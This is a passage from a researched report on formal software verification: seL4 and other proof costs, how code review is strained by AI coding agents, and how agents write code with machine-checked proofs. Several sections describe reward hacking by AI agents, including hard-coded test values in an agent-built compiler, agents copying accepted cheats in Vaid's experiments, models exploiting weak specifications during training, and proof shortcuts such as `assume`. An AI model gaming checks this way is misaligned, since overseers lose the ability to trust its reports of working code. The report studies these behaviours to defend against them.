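The last two bugs were in specifications. Chapar's example program for uploading photos was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. But the check tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so it always passed. IronFleet's server carries out a request only once even if the client resends it, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied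 that they had known about the omission and did not consider the guarantee part of the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to say so.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in ordinary use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, so even a perfect protocol proof would have prevented only about 2 percent of them. Another 390 were in data storage and management tools. They cautioned against comparing totals with the three proved systems, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, they found no protocol bugs in the proved systems after a search aimed partly at finding them, which suggests that the proofs worked.

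### Proved arithmetic in web browsers

The most widely used proved code is probably cryptographic. To agree on a secret key, a browser and a website often calculate with numbers of about 255 bits and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed prime such as 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Most processors work with 64 bits at a time, so programmers split each number into pieces and carry between them, as in addition on paper. Fast code postpones the carries, and a mistake in a carry may affect so few inputs that random tests never find it.

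Fiat-Crypto, which Andres Erbsen and colleagues at MIT presented in 2019, generates fast code for cryptographic arithmetic, together with a proof in Rocq that the results are correct. Google included the code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library that Chrome and Android use. Mozilla began using code from HACL*, another verified library, in Firefox in 2017. The proofs for HACL* also rule out memory errors and show that which instructions the program runs does not depend on secret values, which an attacker could otherwise infer from the program's timing.

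Fiat-Crypto's proof covers the arithmetic but not the code that reads messages from the network, so it would not have prevented Heartbleed. The arithmetic is unusually well suited to proof, though, because its specification is about one line long, the primes stay the same for years, and billions of devices can run the same few functions.

### Why a small change can break a long proof

Most programs change far more often than those primes. Maurer argued in 1979 that if a programmer rewrites a subroutine without changing its contract, only that subroutine needs a new proof. In seL4 this held for small optimizations, but not for changes that affected the kernel's invariants.

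The seL4 kernel keeps track of waiting programs in lists where each item points to the next item and the previous one. An invariant states that the pointers in the two directions agree. Any code that writes to memory could damage a list, so every operation in the kernel has to preserve the invariant, including operations that have nothing to do with lists. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated, and these took 80 percent of the effort in the first proof step.

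The two seL4 papers give the cost of several changes.

| Change | Effort or size | Effort to prove it again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | about 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| New request that combines existing ones | 1 day | less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply | less than 5 percent of the code | about 1 person-year |

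The last change shows how one new feature can break existing proofs across the kernel. A program in seL4 can act on something only if it holds a capability, a token that grants permission. The designers added a single-use capability for answering a message, which the kernel creates when the message arrives and deletes after the reply. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and many proofs relied on this. Some of those conditions did not hold for the new capability, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel, which took 17 percent as much effort as the original proof.

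This partly supports De Millo and colleagues, who had doubted that a proof would survive small edits. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016), writing about Verdi in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, likewise called repeated verification "inevitable". Having to redo proofs can also discourage improvements. seL4's fastest verified routine for passing a message took 227 processor cycles in 2014, while an unverified version took 188. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but expected less and less benefit from each new round of proof. However, verified code no longer needs fixes for departures from its specification, which are a common reason for changing code.

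### When a proof was worth its price

Kleppmann says proof is rare because, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proof that would remove them. The seL4 figures give a rough idea of when a proof would cost less than the bugs.

At $139,000 per person-year, the 20.5 person-years spent on specifications, tools and proofs cost about $2.84 million. The proof found 144 defects in the C code, but testing and review would have caught many of these anyway. Suppose they had caught 85 percent, which is Jones's estimate for American projects in 2011. About 22 defects would then have reached users, and

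$2,840,000 ÷ 22 ≈ $129,000.

On these assumptions, the proof saves money if the average remaining defect would have cost more than $129,000. A team that already had the tools might need 6 person-years for a similar proof, or about $832,000, which lowers the threshold to about $38,000 per defect. Counting the design errors from the first proof step would lower the threshold further, but counting the cost of later changes would raise it.

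For an office program of the same size, a bug might cost $2,000 in repairs and lost time. Twenty-two such bugs would cost $44,000, about a twentieth of the price of the cheaper proof. For software in an aircraft or a pacemaker, a single bug could cost more than the whole project. Klein similarly concluded that the method does not suit "casual software development" but can be attractive for systems that need high assurance.

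Buyers of those systems were already paying heavily for other assurance. By an industry rule of thumb, certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, cost about $1,000 per line. The $10,000 figure in the 2009 seL4 paper was "an embarrassing typo", according to the 2014 paper. Klein admitted that the comparison with seL4 is not entirely fair, because certification mainly concerns security properties and involves more than verification.

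*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (Heiser, 2016) compared seL4 with Pistachio, an unverified kernel from a similar university setting, and found that seL4 had cost only two to three times as much. Heiser, one of seL4's designers, expected to close the gap within a few years by generating C code and part of its proof automatically. In an early trial on two functions of a file system, this reduced the proof effort per line by about 60 percent. He warned against reading too much into such small pieces of code, because effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. At that rate, a program ten times as long as seL4 would take a hundred times the 11 person-years spent on seL4's proofs, or about 1,100. Klein expected ordinary applications to take less effort than this because they divide more easily into independent parts, but he still thought proving millions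 of lines fully correct was infeasible.

Almost all of these costs are for skilled labour, and they could fall sharply if AI does the work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an AI system that took about four days over a proof comparable to one that had taken the researcher several months. Even if proofs become cheaper, a developer may reasonably skip one that would save everyone else money, because, as Kleppmann notes, users bear much of the cost of bugs. After the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, for example, the websites that used the library had to replace their own keys.

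## Whether human review can keep up with unattended coding agents, 2021 to 2026

The estimate of the seL4 proof's value assumed that testing and review would catch most defects anyway. That depends on reviewers having time to read what others write, and until 2021 people typed nearly all code themselves. GitHub then released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) describes Copilot as the first code generator based on a large language model to reach programmers at scale. Programmers saw Copilot's suggestions before accepting them, but the agents that followed in 2025 could write, run and revise a whole change with nobody watching.

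### How much code the agents write

Before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its own software. By May 2026, the share was above 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is required for selling shares to the public, on 26 October and amended it a week later. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributions in September, according to the amended version, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

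The growth in output per engineer is less clear. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing puts the average for the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The difference may partly reflect real growth and partly the use of an average, which a few engineers running many agents can raise without changing the typical engineer's output. Anthropic also warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, though reviewers still have to read the lines that accomplish little.

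The median developer in the Google study spent 2.6 hours a week on review. If reading time grew in proportion to the amount of code, the same developer would need about 21 hours a week for 8 times as much code and 117 hours for 45 times as much. At either volume, people would have to read faster, read less or leave the reading to machines.

### The argument for making agents supply proofs

Kleppmann made a short case for proof in December 2025. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, made a longer one two months later in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* Put together, their argument runs as follows:

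1. AI systems write code faster than people can review it.
2. The code looks right and usually works, so people stop reading it carefully.
3. Some of it is wrong, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.
4. A machine can check a proof without getting tired, and a proof covers every input.
5. The system that writes the code should therefore also supply a proof, and people should read the specification.

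De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as evidence that people stop reading diffs, the lists of changed lines: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." De Moura adds that Karpathy later described a more cautious routine for code he cares about, and wrote a serious project of his own by hand. So Karpathy read more closely when more was at stake, which is sensible if he judged the stakes correctly.

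De Moura imagines an AI system rewriting a library that encrypts web traffic. The new version passes every test, but one branch in the code depends on the secret key, so the running time varies slightly with the key, and an attacker who measures it can learn something about the key. Tests that compare outputs cannot detect this because the outputs are correct. A reviewer could easily miss one branch among thousands of lines, but an attempt to prove that no branch depends on the key would fail.

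His Heartbleed example is less convincing. He points out that the bug survived two years of code review, and that reviewers and testers of AI-written code rely on the same defences. But a team improving a fuzz-testing tool and an expert reading line by line both found it. A programming language that checks every memory access would also have stopped it, without any formal proof.

Kleppmann expects programmers to ignore AI-written code just as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces. However, programmers stopped reading machine code long before anyone had proved a compiler correct. They trusted compilers because huge numbers of programs had passed through the same few tools, so somebody usually ran into any error and reported it. An agent writes a new program each time, which nobody has used before. The history of compilers therefore shows that heavy use can replace reading, but it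 gives less reason to trust code that has just been written.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that nothing cheaper than a proof can do the missing reader's job.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to review. It studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared how each developer's monthly output changed after they began using AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

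Output doubled, though this took ten months, and review changed more than output did. The researchers could not determine exactly how much of the increase in output came from AI, because some of the AI reached all developers at once. They estimated that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

| | Before the target | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
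| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 went through without a human reviewer. The later equivalent is about 99 out of 310, so the amount of unreviewed work grew roughly ninefold. People reviewed about 211 of those 310, up from 89 of the original 100, but they commented on only about 65, up from 39. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comments.

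This supports the claim that review time becomes the limit, since reviewers had too much code to read, whoever had written it. It gives less support to the idea that people approve AI-written code with little scrutiny because a machine wrote it. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes also drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging.

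### What reverts can and cannot show

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. One would expect that share to have risen if hurried review had let many more bad changes through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were also not noticeably more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the software.

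Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is better than repairing it. Revert counts therefore mostly reflect errors that show up quickly and are easy to locate. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and OpenSSL's developers then repaired it by adding the missing check, which would not have counted as a revert. Much of the AI-written code at the company had been in use for five months or less when the study ended, because the share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025.

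At the level of AI use in April 2026, however, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, while pull requests of all kinds had grown 1.8 times, which could mean that quality had fallen. The company's records did not show whether the extra fixes repaired old errors or new ones. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say that they cannot rule out slower damage. A company whose reviewers had stopped finding rare errors could have produced the same numbers.

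### How people review AI-written code elsewhere

Code in public GitHub projects gets less human attention than the company's did. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared pull requests by AI systems and by people in the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones got no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. People who took part often told the agent what to do next and did not judge the code separately. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, for changes made with AI, contributors who did not own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written by people alone. The lighter scrutiny of non-owners who use AI is worrying because they are the contributors least likely to notice that an agent has misunderstood the project.

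*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The rate fell below 30 percent for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents. Their rate was only about 50 percent before agents were in use, so some of them had never relied much on review.

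Some evidence suggests that reviewers don't neglect AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their own company. Whether reviewers read AI-generated code carefully seems to depend mostly on who submits it and how much other code is waiting for review.

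### Why a reader may misjudge plausible code

Even a reviewer with enough time may do worse on AI-written code. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that programmers who did not understand unfamiliar code usually could not make a change to it work, so making the change tested their understanding. When an agent supplies a change that already passes the automatic checks, reviewers no longer have that test and must judge their own understanding, which people do poorly. In one well-known experiment, students thought they could explain how a sewing machine or a can opener works, but lost that confidence when asked to do so.

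Spinellis also argues that people's mistakes often come from a lapse or a wrong assumption, which a colleague who thinks differently may spot. A language model produces likely continuations of text, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code.

Automation bias, which means placing unwarranted trust in an automated system and checking less as a result, makes this worse. Research in other fields distinguishes two effects. People accept wrong suggestions, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, and they overlook what the system left out, such as error handling. Code reviewers were already worst at catching missing checks, and automation bias would make them miss more. But the experiments behind this argument tested people on other tasks, and Spinellis gives no measurement of how many more errors reviewers miss when a machine wrote the code.

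### How often AI-written code is wrong

Published figures on defects are hard to interpret. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Wessling for the finding that 45 percent of code samples from AI models failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. The same 45 percent appears in a 2025 report by Veracode, a company that sells security testing, which used tasks chosen because they invite known weaknesses. The figure therefore measures how often older models failed on hard cases, and de Moura overstates it when he writes that nearly half of AI-generated code fails basic security tests.

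Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools. They found at least one recognizable weakness in 12.1 percent of the files, with the highest rate in Python. Without a comparable rate for human-written files, this result doesn't show whether AI made the code worse.

For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), researchers ran analysis tools on code in more than 6,000 repositories immediately before and after each change by one of five AI assistants, which separates problems the assistant introduced from those already there. A paper by He and colleagues cites the study as evidence that AI-written code adds technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. It also cites a controlled experiment by Borg and others in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than other code. Analysis tools detect only known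 patterns, so they would miss a mistake like accepting a negative number of vacation days.

Anthropic says that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. This is an opinion from a company that sells the model, but if it is roughly right, most defect rates from 2025 are too high for the agents of late 2026. Even at equal quality, 8 times as much code would contain many more defects.

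### Agents that aim at the check

People who write code usually want the program to work and use tests to check whether it does. An agent that works until its tests pass may instead exploit flaws in how its work is graded, passing the tests without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a database, and the only measure is how many records it saves per second. The fastest program replies "saved" without storing anything. A test that saves a record and reads it back will catch this. The agent could then keep the records in temporary memory, which passes the new test but loses everything when the power fails. Anyone watching would ask why nothing was being written to disk, but an unattended agent hands over a faster database with passing tests. A specification that every record reported as saved must survive a restart rules out both tricks, if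 the proof's model of the machine includes restarts.

Anthropic used a team of agents to produce a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel and several large databases, but according to de Moura, it also contains hard-coded values whose only purpose is to satisfy its test suite. He concedes that tests with randomly generated inputs would probably expose them, but argues that a system optimized strongly enough to pass can learn to fit any fixed set of tests.

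Agents that work together can also learn such tricks from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

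Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. A sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also had a large effect. With it, 30 of 68 single agents cheated before seeing another agent do so.

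Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better, cutting the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84 in another experiment. Replacing the agent with a new one also helped. On a new problem, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again. When a new agent took over with the old one's notes, 39 percent did, close to the 32 percent among agents whose first record had been empty.

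The results vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study ranked models differently, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. The agents had no honest way to pass, which is unusual in a well-kept project, so the experiments are most relevant where a check is wrong and nobody is there to fix it. An agent that has to supply a proof would be in the same position if the specification were mistaken.

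### How far other checks can replace the reader

Whatever replaces human readers has to handle the volume as well as the difficulty. At the 85 percent removal rate that Jones estimated, 15 defects in every 100 reach users. Suppose a company writes V times as much code with the same rate of mistakes and wants no more defects than before to reach its users. It then has to remove this share of them:

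1 − 0.15 ÷ V

The answer is about 95 percent for 3.1 times as much code, which matches the growth in pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. It is about 98 percent for 8 times as much code.

AI reviewers are the most common substitute, and lack of time doesn't limit them. Anthropic has Claude read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful gain, because the engineers' existing checks had missed all of these bugs. If the same held for every remaining defect, it would cut 15 in 100 to 10, enough to offset producing 1.5 times as much code. The test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer raised. A reviewer based on the same model as the author may also share its blind spots, though that was plainly not the problem in Vaid's experiment, where the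 reviewer recognized almost every cheat.

Stronger tests help most against agents that fit their code to the tests they can see. A company can keep some tests hidden from the agent. It can also state a general property, such as that sorting a list never loses an item, and check it on thousands of random lists. The agent cannot hard-code the answers because the lists are generated after it writes the code. These tests take little effort once someone has stated the property, but they rarely catch an error that affects one input in billions.

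Another approach is to accept that some errors will get through and limit the damage they do. In a staged release, a company sends a small part of its traffic to the new version, watches for failures and returns to the old version if they appear. If a service with a million requests a day sends 1 percent of them to the new version, an error that affects one request in a thousand will appear about ten times on the first day. An error that occurs only when the input is `INT_MIN` would take nearly 1,200 years to appear on average, if every 32-bit value is equally likely.

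Attackers trigger bugs deliberately, and some failures show no signs that monitoring could detect. A server with Heartbleed kept running normally while it leaked passwords. Reverting to the old version would have stopped the leak but not made the stolen keys secret again.

### Where a missing reader calls for a proof

The argument that AI makes proof necessary fails for software such as an internal dashboard or a new button in an office program. Users notice the errors, developers can undo them, and hidden tests, an AI reviewer and a staged release will deal with most of them. The company that doubled its output sells roughly this kind of software, and its stable revert rate is consistent with this.

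The argument for formal proof holds for code whose errors stay hidden in ordinary use and cause irreversible damage, provided its requirements are short enough for people to check. Encryption is the clearest example. Others are code that controls who may read a file, processes messages from untrusted sources, or ensures that saved data survives a crash. Much of this code warranted proof before agents existed. Agents strengthen the argument because they can rewrite such code in an afternoon, and because the experts who might once have read it line by line now have many times as much code to read.

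Payroll software is a harder case. A wrong pay rule can cost employees money for months before anyone notices, so it matters if no person reads the code. But a payroll like the French railway's has no short specification that an agent could prove its program against. If another agent wrote a long one, the unread text would be the specification instead of the program.

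## How AI agents write code together with its proof, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent that has to supply a proof with its code usually finds one by trial and error. It writes a draft, runs the proof checker, reads the error message and tries again. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces the use of general-purpose language models with Lean's tools to COPRA, a 2023 system that passed the proof software's messages back to GPT-4. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) named the practice "vericoding", which means generating formally verified code from a formal specification. In "vibe coding", by contrast, the model works from a description in ordinary language and nobody proves the code correct.

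Published success rates for the proof step range from 5 percent in 2025 to 100 percent in October 2026. Better models explain part of the rise. The rest comes from differences between tests in who supplies the specification, how strictly it is checked and how many tries the model gets.

### The generate, check and repair loop

A full run goes through these steps:

1. Somebody states a requirement in ordinary language, such as "divide x by y and return the quotient and the remainder".
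2. A person or a model turns the requirement into a formal specification.
3. The model writes the code.
4. The model adds whatever the checker needs to connect the code to the specification. For Dafny or Verus these are annotations such as loop invariants, and for Lean or Rocq it is a proof.
5. A script searches the model's text for forbidden shortcuts, and the checker runs on the whole file.
6. If either finds a fault, the model receives the error messages along with its failed file and writes a new version.

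The loop ends when the file passes or the model runs out of tries. Bursuc and colleagues started from a finished specification and allowed five tries on most tasks. Between tries, their models could change the code to make the proof easier, but not the specification.

The script in step 5 is necessary because every proof language has ways to skip a proof. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. Bursuc and colleagues also prepared for a subtler trick, though no model tried it. A model could open a comment in one block of its answer and close it in a later block, which would make the specification between them part of the comment.

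### The division program in Dafny

Suppose somebody asks an agent for the division program that Hoare proved by hand, and supplies a specification in Dafny. The agent writes the part between the outer braces:

```dafny
method Divide(x: int, y: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires x >= 0
  ensures x == r + y * q
  ensures 0 <= r < y
{
  r := x;
  q := 0;
  while y <= r
  {
    r := r - y;
    q := q + 1;
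  }
}
```

The word `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. Dafny rejects the file because it cannot prove the postconditions or that the loop ends.

The code gives the right answer for every positive y, but the agent left out the loop invariants that Dafny needs to prove it. Dafny checks the program without running the loop, so it reasons about what follows the loop using only the invariants and the fact that the loop's test has become false. With no invariants, Dafny can establish only that r < y about the final values of r and q, which does not imply 0 ≤ r or x = r + y·q.

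The agent reads the messages and adds two lines below the loop's test:

```dafny
  while y <= r
    invariant 0 <= r
    invariant x == r + y * q
```

Dafny can now prove both invariants and, from them, the postconditions. Only the message about termination remains. To prove termination, Dafny looks for a quantity that decreases with each pass through the loop, and here it tries r − y. Each pass lowers this quantity by y, so it decreases only if y is positive, but the specification allows y to be 0.

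When y is 0, no number r satisfies 0 ≤ r < 0, so no program that finishes can meet the specification. The right repair is to add the precondition `requires y > 0`. Dafny then accepts the program.

But that line is part of the specification, which somebody else wrote, and it requires every caller to prove that its divisor is positive. The agent ought to report the problem and ask. It could also get the file accepted more quickly by writing `assume y > 0;` at the top of its code, or by marking the loop and the method with `decreases *`, which switches off the termination check. A script that compares the specification before and after and searches for `assume` would catch both.

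Dijkstra thought finding the invariant was the step that needed invention, and current models can often find one for short programs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that reverses the digits of a number. It moves digits one at a time from `cur` to `res`, so for 123 the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Claude Opus 5.5 chose the invariant that neither number is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the expected answer. It completed the proof in about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean, and Lean's official check accepted its third submission. An existing proof in Verus used nearly the same invariant, but the agent had not seen that proof.

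### Dafny and Verus compared with Lean and Rocq

In Dafny, the agent proved the division program with two lines of annotation because the solver completed the rest of the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq needs many more lines, but it gives the model more feedback. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VERINA* that solvers are black boxes, which makes a failed proof hard to debug. Lean displays what remains to be proved after each step, so a model can see where its proof failed.

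In 2025, models did far better with the automated verifiers. Bursuc and colleagues translated many of the same specifications into all three languages and tested nine models on them.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

They suggested several reasons. Dafny's integers can be any size, but a Verus proof must also rule out overflow, which breaks `abs`. Verus is also newer, so models had seen less of it in training. They thought the Lean that models had trained on was mostly mathematics. Their setup also showed the model Lean's feedback only five times per task, while a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

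Later results support the explanation about feedback. Yao first repeated the original procedure with newer models on 423 of the Lean specifications. Without step-by-step reasoning, the American commercial models did about as well as their predecessors. Yao then let the models work as agents, with a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library and up to 50 model calls per task. In this setup, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 percent of the tasks.

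The choice of language therefore depends less than it did on what models can handle, but it still affects the trusted base, which for Verus includes the solver. However, Verus works on Rust code directly. Serbanuta and colleagues first had to translate each Rust program into Lean, and a translation mistake could make a proof apply to the wrong program. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the output matched that of the Rust versions every time. These tests are good evidence that the translator is correct, but they don't prove it.

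### Searching among partial proofs

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model with ten tries does better by starting afresh each time or by repairing its last attempt. The model was given the specification and code for 200 programming-contest problems in Rust and asked for a Verus proof of each. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5 percent of the programs with ten fresh starts and 48.5 percent with ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its failed proof and the error messages, so the messages evidently helped a good deal.

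Repair works badly when the idea behind the first draft is wrong, because the model keeps patching a proof that cannot succeed. Search methods keep several unfinished proofs and choose which to continue. For example, a model might try to prove the division program with only the invariant x = r + y·q. It can prove that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass preserves it, but it cannot prove 0 ≤ r at the end. A search procedure can save the two finished parts and try different changes in separate copies of the proof, such as adding 0 ≤ r to the invariant in one of them.

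Yao built two such systems in Lean, one that branched from unfinished proofs and one that branched from an agent's whole working history, including what it had tried and read. The second system solved more of the moderately difficult tasks than a single agent did and used less text. The single agent did better on the hardest tasks, where Yao found that working without interruption mattered most.

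Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, had a model split each Lean proof into smaller goals, prove them separately and repair the pieces that failed. With the same model, this raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2 percent with plain repair to 69.2 percent. It also solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved VERINA tasks. These are useful gains, but Yao's results suggest that a strong model with enough feedback can achieve most of the same success without elaborate search.

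### Training on the checker's verdict

Unlike search, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A proof checker can supply the score without human grading.

Tan trained open models using Dafny's verification results as the training signal, and the share of verified answers rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. Much of this gain came from answers that exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem, which the models learned to do without anyone pointing out the weaknesses. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and trained again, this time letting the model see error messages and revise its answers, and the rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

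A second problem is that a verdict of pass or fail often teaches nothing. A common training method compares a group of attempts at the same task and gives each one the weight

(its score − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If all eight attempts in a group fail, every score equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them, even if one attempt was one line short of a proof.

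Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. For each task, they count in advance what the verifier has to prove in each category, such as postconditions or array bounds. An attempt's score starts as the weighted average of the shares it proves in each category. They add 2 points for a complete proof that leaves the specification unchanged, subtract 1 for changing the specification, and subtract 3 for assuming something that needed proof.

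The division program, with y > 0 among its preconditions, has two postconditions to prove, so its attempts would score as follows.

| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Proves both postconditions | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Uses only the invariant x = r + y·q, so cannot prove 0 ≤ r | 0.5 |
| Deletes the postcondition it cannot prove | 0 at most |
| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Writes `assume false`, from which anything follows | −2 at most |

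The model now scores higher if it fails honestly than if it cheats successfully. It also cannot raise its score by writing a trivial invariant such as `true`, because the list of things to prove does not depend on what it writes.

Ma and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model to write Dafny code with its proof and tested it on tasks kept out of training.

| Training | Tasks verified |
|---|---|
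| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating finished proofs | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% |
| Partial credit with penalties | 93.5% |

They think imitation did harm because finished proofs show what a repair looks like but not which repair to try after a particular failure. For each method, they reported the score of the saved version of the model that did best on the test tasks. This inflates all the trained models' scores somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap between 71.0 and 93.5 percent. When the model only had to add annotations to correct code, partial credit gained almost nothing over pass or fail, 76.7 against 75.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6 percent of the same code-writing tasks without this training, so the method may be most valuable for making smaller, cheaper models good at proof.

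They also tried the method on real bug reports from Python projects. The agent had to write a small verified program that captured the required behaviour and, separately, a patch for the project. By the end of training, the best results were 88.1 percent for verifying the small program and 72.5 percent for patches that passed the project's hidden tests. The proof applied to the small program, which was only a model of the software, so it did not guarantee that the patch was correct.

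### Three benchmarks and their changing scores

VERINA, which Ye and colleagues published in May 2025, has 189 short programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model they tested, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent, a correct specification for 52.3 percent and an acceptable proof for 4.9 percent, with one try each. A model specialized in theorem proving reached 11.2 percent on proofs in one try. With up to 64 rounds of repair, the best result was 20.1 percent.

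CLEVER, also from 2025, is a stricter benchmark of 161 tasks in Lean. The model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed 1 of the 161 tasks.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer agent systems on CLEVER, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 59 of the 161 tasks. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that the reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the tasks. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

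Fifteen of the references contained "and" where they needed "if … then". For example, a specification might need to require that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest number. Written with "and", it requires every list to be non-empty, which no program can guarantee. Four more tasks were impossible for other reasons. One depended on the Collatz conjecture, which states that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing any odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Nobody had proved the conjecture, so no agent could prove that a program following the sequence would stop.

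A good answer can fail even when the reference specification is correct. For example, the English description may not say what to return for an empty list, so two sensible specifications can differ on that case and cannot be proved equivalent. Sosso and colleagues therefore also counted programs that an agent had proved against its own specification, provided that the specification was a defensible reading of the description. Opus 4.6 solved 151 of the 157 possible tasks (96.2 percent) by this measure.

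That figure is less certain than the 59 because the agents themselves judged which readings were defensible, although the researchers inspected Claude's judgements. Whether an agent finished a proof also did not indicate whether the specification was sound, since Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references.

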